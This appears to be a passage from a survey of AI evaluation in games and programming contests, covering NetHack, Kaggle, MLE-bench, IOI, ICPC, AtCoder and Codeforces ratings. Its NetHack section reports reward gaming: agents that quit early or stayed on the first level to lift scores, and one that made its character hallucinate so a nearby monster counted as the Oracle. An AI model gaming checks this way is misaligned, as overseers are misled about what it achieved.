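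AutoAscend's rules for food help explain this. Its character ate fresh, safe corpses, used stored rations when hungry, and prayed when about to faint, but at most once every 500 turns. A NetHack player can write these rules down in minutes, but a learning agent has to discover them from the score, which is hard because starvation is the delayed result of many earlier choices and prayer is rarely the right action.

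No entry came close to winning the game. On the NetHack players' wiki, scores below 2,000 count as beginner level for most characters, so AutoAscend was only somewhat better than a beginner. In a sample of 20,000 games won by humans, the average score was 6.98 million.

### How agents gain points without getting closer to winning

The organisers chose the median because a few very high scores can't raise it much, but it also gave teams little reason to push strong characters further into the dungeon. If an agent's median is 3,000 points, turning a 10,000-point game into a 100,000-point game leaves the median unchanged, while turning a 1,000-point game into a 4,000-point game can raise it. Teams therefore concentrated on weak characters such as tourists and healers.

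Hambro and colleagues found that some agents quit a game once their score passed a certain threshold, which saved time for other games. The second-placed hand-written bot quit 44% of its games, and the best neural entry quit 46%. Some agents also stayed on the first level, where they met fewer dangerous monsters and could collect points for a while, although they couldn't win without leaving it. Many of them eventually starved because they didn't explore enough to find food.

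In human games of NetHack, the score is a reasonable guide to how well someone played, since people who win usually score highly, although some experts try to win with as few points as possible. It became a worse guide when teams optimised for it directly. Similarly, an agent playing the Atari game Kangaroo can score points by punching monkeys without ever rescuing the joey.

A more specific target can fail too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment where an agent had to find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. The agent learned to make its character hallucinate, which makes NetHack draw monsters as other creatures. The environment checked for the Oracle's symbol next to the player, so it counted the task as complete when a nearby monster was drawn as the Oracle.

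Later studies therefore often report a different measure. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) uses one from *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on NetHack and other games. This measure converts the dungeon level and experience level an agent reaches into a percentage, using curves based on recorded human games. Collecting gold on the first level no longer raises an agent's result. The measure is still a substitute for winning, and an agent could presumably exploit it by descending to levels where its character is too weak to survive.

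### Language models on NetHack in 2026

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won a game of NetHack. In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, Kenny (2026) thinks this was the first win by an agent based on a language model. In January, Kenny had watched several models struggle despite a carefully built harness. This time the model wrote its own harness, including tools for routine tasks and files that served as its memory, and won on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns. In November, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, announced a win at the software company Antithesis.

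GPT-6 Astra's win shows that such a system can win, and a single ascension would have outranked every entry in the 2021 challenge under its scoring rules. The win is much weaker evidence of how often the system would succeed, because one success in three attempts is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 1% to more than 80%. The conditions were also more favourable than the challenge's. The system played a Valkyrie, one of the easier roles, while the challenge rotated through all of them, and Kenny describes the run as open-book, with the game's source code included. The challenge allowed about a day for 4,096 games, or about 21 seconds each, which would rule out a model that reasons at length about its moves.

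More tightly controlled tests use far fewer games than the challenge did. *AutoMem* (2026) reports that BALROG plays five NetHack games by default, so one lucky descent can noticeably change the average. Studies also use different harnesses. BALROG's official agent gives the model its last 16 observations and no tools. *PRO-LONG* (2026) compared this with Glyphbox, a harness that can find paths and explore automatically, and with its own method, which gives a coding agent a searchable log of past play. The coding agent did better with the log than without it.

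### Public and private leaderboards on Kaggle

In a typical Kaggle contest, entrants predict something from data, such as whether a scan shows a disease. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes how the data are usually divided. Entrants receive the correct answers only for the training set. The organisers use part of the remaining data to score submissions on a public leaderboard during the contest, and the rest for a private leaderboard that decides the final ranking.

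The private leaderboard is necessary because entrants learn a little about the public test data from each public score, and can overfit to it by submitting repeatedly. Suppose an entrant submits 100 models that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the public leaderboard uses 3,600 examples. The standard deviation of each public score due to chance is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 3,600), or about 0.67 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the 100 will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above 80%, or about 81.7%, but its expected private score is still 80%.

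Entrants can also deliberately work out some of the hidden answers by making small changes to their predictions and watching the score. They can then use these answers as extra training data. Some might post an inflated public score just to discourage their rivals.

A well-known contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, drew nearly 2,000 participants. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team in first place on the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to improve its public score, and it finished eighth on the private one. The team had clearly overfitted, but it still ranked near the top. The paper also reports that resampling the test data to check the final ranks showed that first place was secure, while second and third could easily have changed places.

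Overfitting on this scale seems to be unusual. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied about 120 Kaggle competitions. Sculley and colleagues, who say the finding surprised them, report that public rankings predicted private ones remarkably well, even in contests with thousands of teams. One likely reason is that an entrant's models tend to make many of the same mistakes, so their scores vary less than in the example above and the entrant gains less by picking the best one.

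*The Ladder* (2015) found a similar result in one contest to predict the quality of photographs, which had 1,830 submissions. The top 50 submissions did slightly worse on the public data than on the private data. However, the paper selected those 50 by their private scores, which would tend to leave out the submissions that had overfitted most. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows exceptions to the general pattern, in competitions with large differences between the two leaderboards.

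Agreement between the leaderboards doesn't rule out flaws in the data. Both usually draw on the same pool, so a flaw there can raise both scores. In the radio-telescope contest where timestamps revealed the labels, a model that used the timestamps could have done equally well on both. Sculley and colleagues give several other examples, including an earthquake-prediction contest in which a few teams found a research paper that had already published a graph and summary statistics of the test data.

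### Should competitions be the standard for generative AI?

Sculley and colleagues note that researchers traditionally draw a model's training and test examples at random from the same source, so success means doing well on more examples of the same kind. But people expect generative AI to handle new tasks. Because Sculley and colleagues treat any published test as leaked, they conclude that the field needs what competitions already provide: a steady supply of new tasks, with many systems attempting each one at the same time.

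Organisers can limit the benefit of memorising old solutions by testing models on problems they haven't seen. For one mathematics contest, an international team wrote new problems. In the Konwinski Prize, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, organisers freeze the submitted models for three months and then test them on faults reported during that time. The ARC Prize, which also runs on Kaggle, uses unfamiliar puzzles for a similar reason.

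The argument about leaks is strong but hard to apply in practice. Kaggle's most secure format requires entrants to hand over a model that runs without network access, but companies usually offer their strongest proprietary models only through a network connection. Under Sculley and colleagues' rule, testing such a model leaks the test. They propose that the companies agree not to collect or train on evaluation data, which would help but would rely on trust rather than a technical safeguard. Kaggle's Game Arena, where language models play one another at games such as chess, avoids the problem differently, because opponents create new positions as they play.

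Computing time is another limit. In the final round of MineRL's first contest, 13 finalists could each submit five training procedures that ran for six days, for a total of up to 390 machine-days. The deadlines slipped and the results were late. Nobody could retrain a leading language model from scratch in this way, so competitions for generative AI generally compare finished models or the systems entrants build around them. These competitions can show which system performs best, but they give much weaker evidence than MineRL's restricted track did about which learning algorithm is best.

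Most contests also cover one narrow task with one scoring rule. Sculley and colleagues cite a contest on the stability of mRNA vaccines in which entrants improved on the best existing predictions by 25% in four weeks. The methods also worked on much longer molecules than those in the contest. This is good evidence for that task, but to draw wider conclusions, Sculley and colleagues recommend analysing many contests together, as medical researchers do with trials. Because sponsors choose the topics, even a hundred contests may leave out much of what people use AI for. Sculley and colleagues list underrepresented problems as something for such analyses to investigate.

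Winning entries are often ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. An ensemble of ten models may win by a fraction of a percentage point, and its rank doesn't show whether one of the ten was unusually good or the team was skilled at combining them. Sculley and colleagues combined contest submissions and got little or no improvement over the top entries. They take this as a sign that entrants had already extracted nearly all the useful information from the data. That is a good answer to the worry that deadlines end contests too early, but it makes the winning score even less informative about any single model. Someone choosing one method to develop further would learn more from a comparison that removes one component at a time.

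### MLE-bench and medals for AI agents

*MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark from OpenAI, turns 75 past Kaggle competitions into a test for AI agents. An agent receives each competition's description and data, writes and runs machine learning code, and submits predictions. The benchmark compares the agent's score with the competition's original private leaderboard and awards the medal that a human team with that score would have received.

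The medal thresholds depend on how many teams entered. With at least 1,000 teams, the top 10% get at least a bronze medal, the top 5% at least a silver, and roughly the top ten get gold, with one more gold for every 500 teams. With fewer than 100 teams, a place in the top 40% is enough for bronze. Each medal is meant to reflect a similar level of achievement in every competition, but 20th place out of 50 is surely easier than 100th out of 1,000. As a human reference, *MLE-bench* notes that only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. They had years and could choose their contests, so an agent's percentage of medals is not directly comparable with their records.

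In the original tests, the best agent used OpenAI's o1-preview model and had 24 hours per competition. It earned a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt at each, and in 34.1% when the best of eight attempts counted. In January 2026 the developers of the agent ML-Master 2.0 reported medals in about 56%, with the same 24-hour limit. Agents built on newer models may well have exceeded that since.

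Winners often publish their solutions and discuss them on Kaggle's forums, so contamination is a concern. OpenAI's researchers measured how familiar GPT-4o was with each competition's pages by how accurately it predicted their text, and found no link between familiarity and its scores. They also rewrote the descriptions to disguise which competition each one came from, and the scores barely changed. These results suggest that contamination did little to raise GPT-4o's scores, but they are much weaker evidence about models with later training data, which may include more of the solutions. Even a model that recalls no particular solution can use techniques that didn't exist when the human teams competed.

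The test data also differ from the originals. Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret. In those cases, the researchers set aside part of the public training data as a new test set and compared an agent's score on it with human scores on the old one. If the new set is slightly easier, an agent near a medal threshold can win a medal it would have missed in the real contest.

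## Live programming contests: AtCoder, the ICPC and the IOI

Live programming contests avoid most of the contamination risk in MLE-bench because AI systems attempt the problems before anyone has published an answer. Since 2024, AI companies have run systems at three such contests: the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for secondary-school students; the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams; and the World Tour Finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, which bring together many of the world's best competitive programmers. By August 2026, an AI system had outscored every human contestant at each of them.

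A typical problem describes a task precisely, states how large the inputs can be and gives a few examples. Contestants submit a program, and an automatic judge runs it on hidden tests with strict limits on time and memory. The contests convert the judge's verdicts into scores differently, which affects what kind of system does well.

### How the contests score

At the ICPC World Finals, each team of three shares one computer for five hours. A team gets credit for a problem only if its program passes every hidden test. Teams are ranked by the number of problems solved, with ties broken by penalty time, and the top four win gold medals. According to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted submission, plus 20 minutes for every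 earlier wrong submission. A team that solves a problem after 90 minutes, on its third try, adds 130 minutes.

IOI contestants work alone, on three problems in each of two five-hour sessions. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among *subtasks* with different limits on the input. In a problem about finding the shortest route through a road network, one subtask might allow only 100 towns, which a slow program can handle, and another might allow a million. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best result on each subtask, so two incomplete programs that solve different subtasks earn points for both. About a twelfth of contestants win gold, the next sixth silver and the next quarter bronze. The gold threshold was about 360 out of 600 in 2024, 438.3 in 2025 and 361.12 in 2026, so raw scores from different years are not comparable.

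AtCoder's algorithm final gives more points for harder problems. *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists five problems, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, with no partial credit. Ties again depend on time. The page for a public mirror of the event, *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)*, defines the penalty as the time taken to reach the final score plus five minutes for each incorrect attempt.

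Each AtCoder heuristic contest has a single optimisation problem, chosen so that nobody can compute the best possible answer. Contestants are ranked by how good their programs' answers are. They might have to plan routes for a fleet of delivery vans, for example, with shorter routes earning better scores. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, contestants can resubmit without penalty but must wait five minutes between submissions.

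### AlphaCode and OpenAI's first live entry

DeepMind's AlphaCode, from 2022, generated a huge number of programs and submitted only a few, an approach that many later systems have adopted. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that AlphaCode and its successor AlphaCode 2 wrote up to a million candidates per problem and used hand-designed rules to choose ten. AlphaCode 2 solved nearly twice as many problems as AlphaCode and reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces.

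OpenAI ran a similar system live at the 2024 IOI. It was based on o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, with extra training on programming problems. It worked as follows:

1. It treated each subtask as a separate problem and generated 10,000 programs for it.
2. The model wrote further programs to produce 256 test inputs and to check that the inputs obeyed the rules of the subtask.
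3. The system ran every candidate on these inputs and grouped the ones that gave identical outputs. Programs that always agree probably contain the same mistakes, so submitting several of them would waste attempts.
4. It ranked the groups by a learned estimate of quality and by how their programs did on the available tests.
5. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, moving from subtask to subtask and starting with the hardest.

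The system scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. About half of all contestants win a medal, so it just missed bronze. OpenAI calculated that submitting fifty programs chosen at random would have scored 156 on average, so the system's selection method added almost 60 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362.14, just above the gold threshold, which means it had generated enough good programs for a gold medal but could not identify them.

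OpenAI later ran a newer model, o3, on the same problems. It scored 395.64 within the 50-submission limit, with a much simpler selection rule. OpenAI generated about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. The model often tested a program by writing a slow but simple one and comparing their outputs. OpenAI concluded that training had replaced the hand-designed selection. That is plausible, but o3 was also a stronger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection method. Because the problems were public by then, readers have to rely on OpenAI's report that its training data predated the contest and that a search found no copies of the problems.

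### Three results in 2025

In July 2025, an OpenAI model came second in AtCoder's heuristic final. It worked for ten hours without human help and led early on, but a competitor known as FakePsyho overtook it.

The IOI that summer had an online track for AI systems, with the usual time limits and 50 submissions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, OpenAI's entry beat the other AI systems and would have ranked sixth among the 330 human contestants. OpenAI combined several general-purpose models and used another model and a simple rule to choose among their programs. It did not train any model for the event. Its entry the year before was more specialised but reached only the 49th percentile, compared with the 98th this time.

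At the ICPC World Finals in September, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that GPT-5 and an unreleased model both wrote solutions, and the unreleased model chose which to submit. The first submission was correct for 11 problems, and the last problem took nine submissions. The eight wrong attempts add 160 penalty minutes, but these didn't affect the ranking because no human team solved all 12 problems.

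Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems at the ICPC World Finals. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports a total time of 677 minutes, which would have placed the model second. The total exceeds the contest's five hours because it adds together the time from the start of the contest to each solution.

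One of those ten was Problem C, which no human team solved. The program has to send liquid through a network of ducts to fill a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many possible settings. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority value. For any set of priorities, dynamic programming, a standard technique, finds the best duct settings. Gemini then used a theorem from game theory to reduce the original problem to finding the priorities that make the flow most constrained. As the priorities vary, the quantity to minimise forms a smooth bowl with one lowest point, so the program can find that point by repeatedly comparing two positions and discarding part of the range. None of the steps is new, but a contestant has to see that they fit together, which Gemini did within half an hour. The best human team must have solved every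 problem except this one, including the two that Gemini missed.

AI systems were also improving at the ordinary heuristic contests that AtCoder holds throughout the year. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the Japanese company's agent placed 21st among about 1,000 people in May 2025. A later version won a four-hour contest against 804 people. According to Sakana AI, it found a method that outperformed the one the problem setters had in mind. The agent used several companies' models and a lot of test-time compute. Its typical rank could be considerably lower than one win suggests, since results on a single optimisation problem depend on how well the problem suits the contestant.

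### AtCoder in July 2026

OpenAI's next entry in the AtCoder finals faced stronger competitors and harder problems than those at the IOI or the ICPC. In the algorithm division it scored 8,300 points, the maximum. The best human contestant, who competes as tour1st, scored 4,300, the total for problems A, B and D. No human solved C or E.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that after two hours OpenAI's system had failed several times on both problems D and E, while no human had solved more than one problem. The system solved D after about three hours and E later. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said that these two were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen, and that in tests on earlier contests the system usually finished in under an hour. It would have scored 3,300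 and lost to tour1st if it had solved neither D nor E, but solving just one of them would have given it 5,800 and a comfortable win.

Minaiev described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness that increases test-time compute, and said that six months earlier it could not have solved most of these problems. The harness had no internet access.

The next ICPC finals will not provide a comparison until 4–9 April 2027, the dates ICPC now lists. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* had given them as 15–20 November 2026. The Decoder expected OpenAI to enter the 2026 IOI in August, but the company does not appear to have published a result. The chip company NVIDIA published one, with far more detail about its system than OpenAI has given about its recent ones.

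### What training added to NVIDIA's models

Ficek and colleagues trained two models for programming contests. The smaller, Nano-CC, has 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and uses 3 billion of them at a time. Ultra-CC has 550 billion and uses 55 billion at a time. The researchers collected 22,000 problems from contests and online platforms and paired each with automatic tests for checking programs.

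The main stage was *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate examples. Another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote 1.2 million worked solutions as examples for Nano-CC and about 478,000 for Ultra-CC. The smaller model then went through reinforcement learning. At each step it made 16 attempts at each of 64 problems, and a program earned a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. Because the method compares attempts at the same problem, the model learns nothing from a problem when all 16 attempts succeed or all fail.

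The table shows scores out of 600 on the IOI 2025 problems, where a gold medal required 438.3 points. GenCorrect is the search method the researchers added after training.

| Stage | Nano | Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one program per problem | 130 | 273 |
| After supervised fine-tuning, one program | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning, one program | 291 | Not done |
| GenCorrect, one round (10 submissions) | 361 | 344 |
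| GenCorrect, five rounds (50 submissions) | 468 | 502 |

Training added 161 points to the small model's single-sample score, 150 of them from imitation. Some of the gain is therefore due to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 332 with one program per problem in the same tests. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the original Nano model raised its score only from 130 to about 149. Ultra gained only 31 points from fine-tuning, presumably because it was already much stronger.

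### How GenCorrect searches for a solution

OpenAI's 2024 system generated all its programs before submitting any. GenCorrect works in rounds and uses the judge's scores to improve the next set of programs:

1. *Generate.* The model writes up to 200 programs for a problem in parallel. It sees the whole problem and decides for itself which subtask to attempt.
2. *Select.* The system discards programs that do not compile and picks ten that differ from one another. It starts with the program that ranks highest on simple signs such as whether the code looks complete. It then repeatedly adds the candidate least similar in its text to those already chosen. Each remaining program joins the group of the chosen one it most resembles, and the top-ranked program in each group goes forward.
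3. *Submit.* The judge returns a score for each subtask.
4. *Update.* The system records the best score so far on every subtask.
5. *Refine.* The next prompt contains the problem, these best scores and a few earlier programs with their results. It tells the model to choose one subtask that still has points available and write a new program for it.

The system submits ten programs in each of five rounds, which uses all 50 permitted submissions. Suppose a problem has subtasks worth 20, 30 and 50 points. If one program in the first round solves only the first subtask and another solves only the second, the system has 50 points in total, and it concentrates on the last subtask in the second round.

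This method suits the IOI's scoring. ICPC judges report only whether a program passed, and the gains on the 2025 ICPC problems were small. On average, Nano-CC went from 8.6 solved problems to 9.4 and Ultra-CC from 9.0 to 9.6. Ficek and colleagues point out that the fourth-placed team, which won gold, solved nine. Matching that number does not guarantee a medal, because a system that submits ten programs per round could collect up to 180 penalty minutes on a problem in its first round.

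### A single answer and a contest score

How much training and search each add to the small model's score depends on whether the other is used, so its 468 points can't be split into fixed contributions of 130 from the original model, 161 from training and 177 from search. Ficek and colleagues also measured the score when the model writes 200 programs and the best result on each subtask counts. This raised the original Nano model's score from 130 to 272 and the trained model's from 291 to 461. Training therefore added 161 points without this kind of search and 189 with it, and the search added 142 points without training and 170 with it. The small model needed both training and search to pass the gold threshold.

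The 200-program score assumes 200 submissions, but the rules allow only 50, so it could not be achieved in a contest. When the system generated 200 programs and submitted only ten, Nano-CC scored 361, about 100 points less. GenCorrect recovered those points over the next four rounds.

Search can also greatly improve results without retraining the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. Ficek and colleagues found that it scored 244 points on IOI 2025 with a single sample. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold on the same problems with the same model in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. They generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour and ranked the groups. Gold required 438.3 points, so their search added roughly 190 points or more, allowing for differences between the two test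 set-ups.

GLM-5.2 had the best single-sample score among the ten models in the NVIDIA comparison, 396, so none of them would have won gold with one program per problem. This is a stricter standard than human contestants face, since they can also submit 50 times and see their scores. The single-sample score better indicates what a user gets from asking a model once, while the contest score shows what a whole system can achieve with many attempts and a reliable judge.

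This difference can make published results look contradictory. *LiveOIBench*, a benchmark built from recent informatics olympiads, compared 34 models with human contestants. GPT-5 was the best model and beat most of the contestants on average, but it did not reach the level of the top medallists. Yet GPT-5 wrote 11 of the 12 accepted solutions in OpenAI's winning ICPC entry. The ICPC entry faced different problems and also used another model to choose which programs to submit.

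### NVIDIA's run at the 2026 IOI

For the live contest, Ficek and colleagues used IOI 2025 to choose among possible changes to their system, and made three:

- *A better teacher.* They fine-tuned Ultra on solutions by GLM-5.2, which raised its single-sample score on IOI 2025 from 304 to 356.
- *Lower numerical precision.* They stored the model's numbers less exactly, which made it 3.7 times as fast but cut the single-sample score to 317.
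- *A larger last round.* They generated 1,000 programs in the fifth round where earlier rounds had 200. The model wrote 100 test inputs and a scoring script, and the system submitted the ten programs that did best.

The change in precision shows how much aiming for the best single answer can differ from aiming to do well in a contest. The researchers gave up about 40 points per answer because they expected to gain more from having several times as many answers.

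The system scored 535.4. Xu Qiwen of China scored 498.27, the highest of nearly 400 human contestants, according to Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Ficek and colleagues believe that no AI system had previously outscored the top contestant on any IOI problem set.

After the contest, they ran the ordinary five-round version of GenCorrect five times on the same problems. The runs averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score lies within that range, so the special preparations may have added little. The worst run scored just below Xu. This suggests that systems of this kind usually beat the top human on these six problems, though a single run can fall short. The lead over a typical gold medallist is much larger, since even the worst run was more than 130 points above the gold threshold.

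This evaluation was prospective, so the 2026 problems could not have been in the models' training data or influenced the system's design. That makes it stronger evidence than the scores on IOI 2025. The researchers had removed the 2025 problems from their own training data, but those problems had been public for months, and the data used to train the original models or the teacher could have included them. The researchers had also used the 2025 contest to design the final system.

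### The conditions contestants shared

NVIDIA's run matched the rules that the IOI sets for contestants, but not the resources:

| Condition | Human contestants, IOI 2026 | NVIDIA's system |
|---|---|---|
| Problems and time | Three new problems in each of two five-hour sessions | Same |
| Judge | 50 submissions per problem, at most one a minute | Same |
| Internet | None | None |
| Running code | Allowed | Allowed |
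| Computing | One computer | Up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 processors |
| Attempts | One person's work | Up to 1,800 programs generated per problem |
| Supervision | IOI organisers | None by the IOI |

Ficek and colleagues accept that their comparison gives the systems the same time and submission limits but not equal resources. As with AlphaStar, the win does not show that the model is more efficient than a person.

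Parallel work helps most when speed affects the ranking. Gemini solved eight ICPC problems in 45 minutes, using several agents that each proposed solutions and ran tests. A human team shares one keyboard, so its members often have to wait to type programs they have already worked out. The number of problems solved is therefore a fairer comparison than penalty time. Gemini would have placed second based on both its ten solved problems and its time, while OpenAI's 12 solved problems would have won at any speed within the five hours.

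More computing power does not directly earn more points, because each entrant can submit only a limited number of programs. In 2024 OpenAI's system generated enough programs for gold but scored 213. To benefit from more candidates, a system must be good at choosing among them, which is a useful ability. A person could not match it just by being given the same processors, and a system's win over a person would not be interesting if the system had submitted every program it generated.

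When organisers supervise an AI system's entry, they can vouch for the verdicts on its programs but usually not for how it produced them. AtCoder included the match against OpenAI's agent in its official event, which OpenAI sponsored. VentureBeat reports that the AI systems at the ICPC did not compete alongside the human teams, but that the organisers supervised their participation. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* adds that OpenAI's programs went directly to an official judge. Lin and Cheng note that the ICPC confirmed Gemini's solutions but did not validate "our system, processes, or underlying model".

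When a run has no outside supervision, readers have to take the company's word that nobody helped the system, that it had no internet access and that there was only one attempt. Nothing suggests that NVIDIA broke these rules, and its later runs make the score believable. But a company can also withhold a poor result from a private run, which would make the systems look better than they usually are. Organisers could prevent this by registering AI entries before the contest and publishing every score. They could also ask entrants to disclose how much computing they used and how many programs they generated. Samadi and colleagues point out that companies often keep the methods behind their gold-medal claims secret.

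### What a live contest measures well

A live contest is a strong test of whether a system can solve new, fully specified algorithmic problems. The model may have trained on thousands of older problems, but human contestants have practised on them too, and recognising which known technique applies is part of the skill. A new problem can still resemble an old one more closely than its setters realise, but such resemblance seems unlikely to explain a perfect score on 12 ICPC problems, or success on two AtCoder problems that took the system hours to solve.

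It is also hard to score well without solving the problem, because a program has to work on inputs its author has not seen and a plausible explanation earns no points. At least in contests where a solution is either right or wrong, the score is much closer to the intended achievement than in the NetHack Challenge, where agents could raise their scores by staying on the first level.

The same features limit what one can infer from contest results. Lin and Cheng write that contest skills are "the same skills needed in many scientific and engineering fields", such as designing drugs or microchips. The skills may overlap, but drug design, like most software work, has no complete problem statement and no verdict within seconds. NVIDIA's system depends heavily on such verdicts, since much of its score came from submitting programs and revising them.

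Contests also have very few problems. The IOI has six and the AtCoder algorithm final had five, so one problem that suits a system unusually well or badly can greatly change its result. Results from several contests are more convincing than a single result, although different companies entered different systems and OpenAI's changed every year.

Saturation is now a more pressing limit. Systems have earned perfect scores at the ICPC and AtCoder, so a stronger system could improve on those results only by finishing sooner. Setters can write harder problems, but problems that no human solves would do little to rank the human contestants. Heuristic contests leave more room for improvement, because a better route or schedule usually exists even after a system has beaten every other contestant.

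## Codeforces ratings for language models

The IOI and the ICPC finals take place once a year, so they can't cover the many models that companies release in between. Codeforces holds contests all year and rates every participant on an Elo-type scale, which makes its ratings a popular way to compare new models with human programmers. The site restricts the use of AI in live contests, so researchers normally run a model on past contests and calculate the rating themselves. The same model's rating can differ by hundreds of points depending on how they do this.

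### From a rank to a rating

Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, set out a method that several later studies have used:

1. The model attempts every problem in a past contest, and a judge checks its programs.
2. The researchers calculate its score under the contest's rules, including penalties for wrong submissions, and insert it into the published standings.
3. For any rating the model might have, the Elo formula gives each human's chance of finishing ahead of it. The sum of these chances is the expected number of humans ahead.
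4. The researchers search for the rating at which this expected number matches the model's actual place. The number falls steadily as the rating rises, so only one rating fits.
5. They repeat this for many contests and average the results.

In symbols, the model's rating r has to satisfy

humans ahead = sum over all humans of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − human's rating) / 400))

In a contest with three humans rated 1,400, 1,600 and 1,800, a model that finishes behind one of them gets a rating of about 1,746. At that rating, the humans' chances of beating it are 12%, 30% and 58%, which add up to one. If two humans finish ahead, the chances must add up to two, so the model's rating is about 1,454, nearly 300 points lower.

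Larger fields reduce this effect. With 100 humans at each of the three ratings and 100 of those 300 ahead of the model, its rating is again 1,746, but gaining one place adds only about 3 points. However, a model rarely gains just one place, because many contestants solve the same number of problems and one more solved problem can move it past many of them at once. If the number of humans ahead falls from 100 to 40, the rating rises by about 230 points, to 1,978.

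Quan and colleagues found that most models' ratings varied between contests with a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points. Averaging over 54 contests reduced the standard deviation of the overall rating to around 50, so a difference of 100 points between two models could still be due to chance.

Studies also apply the formula in different ways. The example above counts the humans ahead of the model, as Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) do in *Solvita*, a study of a multi-agent programming system. The formula in *CodeElo* uses the model's rank, which is one higher, so finishing second among the three humans would give 1,454 instead of 1,746. The difference hardly matters in the middle of a large field, but it does at the top. Suppose 10,000 people, all rated 1,500, enter a contest. Under the *Solvita* version, a model gets 2,700 with ten people ahead of it, 2,980 with two and 3,100 with one,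 and no finite rating fits a model that wins. The search in *Solvita* stops at 5,000, so a win counts as 5,000 and could alone raise a twelve-contest average from 2,800 to 2,983. Under the *CodeElo* version, the same win counts as 3,100.

This is a particular problem for strong models in contests meant for weaker programmers. The model's estimated rating can be 2,700 or 3,100 depending on a difference of a few places at the top of the standings, and few human contestants are near either level.

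### How much the test conditions matter

DeepSeek first reported a Codeforces rating of 2,029 for its R1 model and later reported 1,530 for the same version. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce a study of submission order, contest choice and variation between runs, which reports often leave out.

One study assembled 37 Codeforces contests from February to September 2025, with 260 problems in total, and tested five models. Codeforces sorts its contests into divisions, from Division 1 for the strongest programmers to Division 4 for beginners. Each of the study's three experiments used eight contests, two from each division.

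| What changed | Largest difference in rating | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Order of submissions | 394 (Qwen3 235B) | One contest |
| Division | 1,122 (DeepSeek v3.1) | Averages of two contests each |
| Repeating the run | 349 (MiniMax-M2) | Averages of eight contests |

The order of submissions matters because Codeforces penalises wrong submissions made before a correct one. A researcher who has generated several programs for a problem can count a correct one as the first submission, or assume that all the wrong ones came first. These two assumptions gave results 394 points apart in the contest where they differed most. The typical difference was much smaller, and for DeepSeek v3.1 it averaged 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine.

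A neutral choice is to assume that the programs are submitted in random order. If c of N programs are correct, an average of (N − c)/(c + 1) wrong ones come before the first correct one. With two correct programs out of eight, the average is two wrong submissions, compared with none in the best order and six in the worst. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA model, uses expected penalties, with up to eight submissions per problem in 40 contests.

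The choice of division had the largest effect. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2,070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, although the Division 4 problems are easier. Kimi K2 averaged about 2,389 in Division 1 and 1,501 in Division 4. Quan and colleagues, in contrast, found higher ratings in easier contests. Their best model, o1-mini, was rated 1,906 in Division 3 and 1,197 in the contests that combine Divisions 1 and 2. There is therefore no simple way to adjust ratings from reports that used different divisions. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* used only Division 1 contests, while Quan and colleagues left Division 1 out because most models could hardly solve any of its problems.

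Ratings changed between runs because the models solved different problems each time. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,832, 1,503 and 1,483 in three runs on the same eight contests, while Kimi K2's averages stayed within 29 points of one another. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its ratings for the two runs differed by 1,348 points.

These figures are maxima from a small study. A rating averaged over 54 contests should vary much less than one averaged over eight. If the variation is independent between contests, a difference of 349 points would shrink to about 130. The comparison between divisions is even weaker, because two contests per division are too few to separate the effect of the division from quirks of the individual contests. The whole collection has only three contests from Division 1 and three from Division 4.

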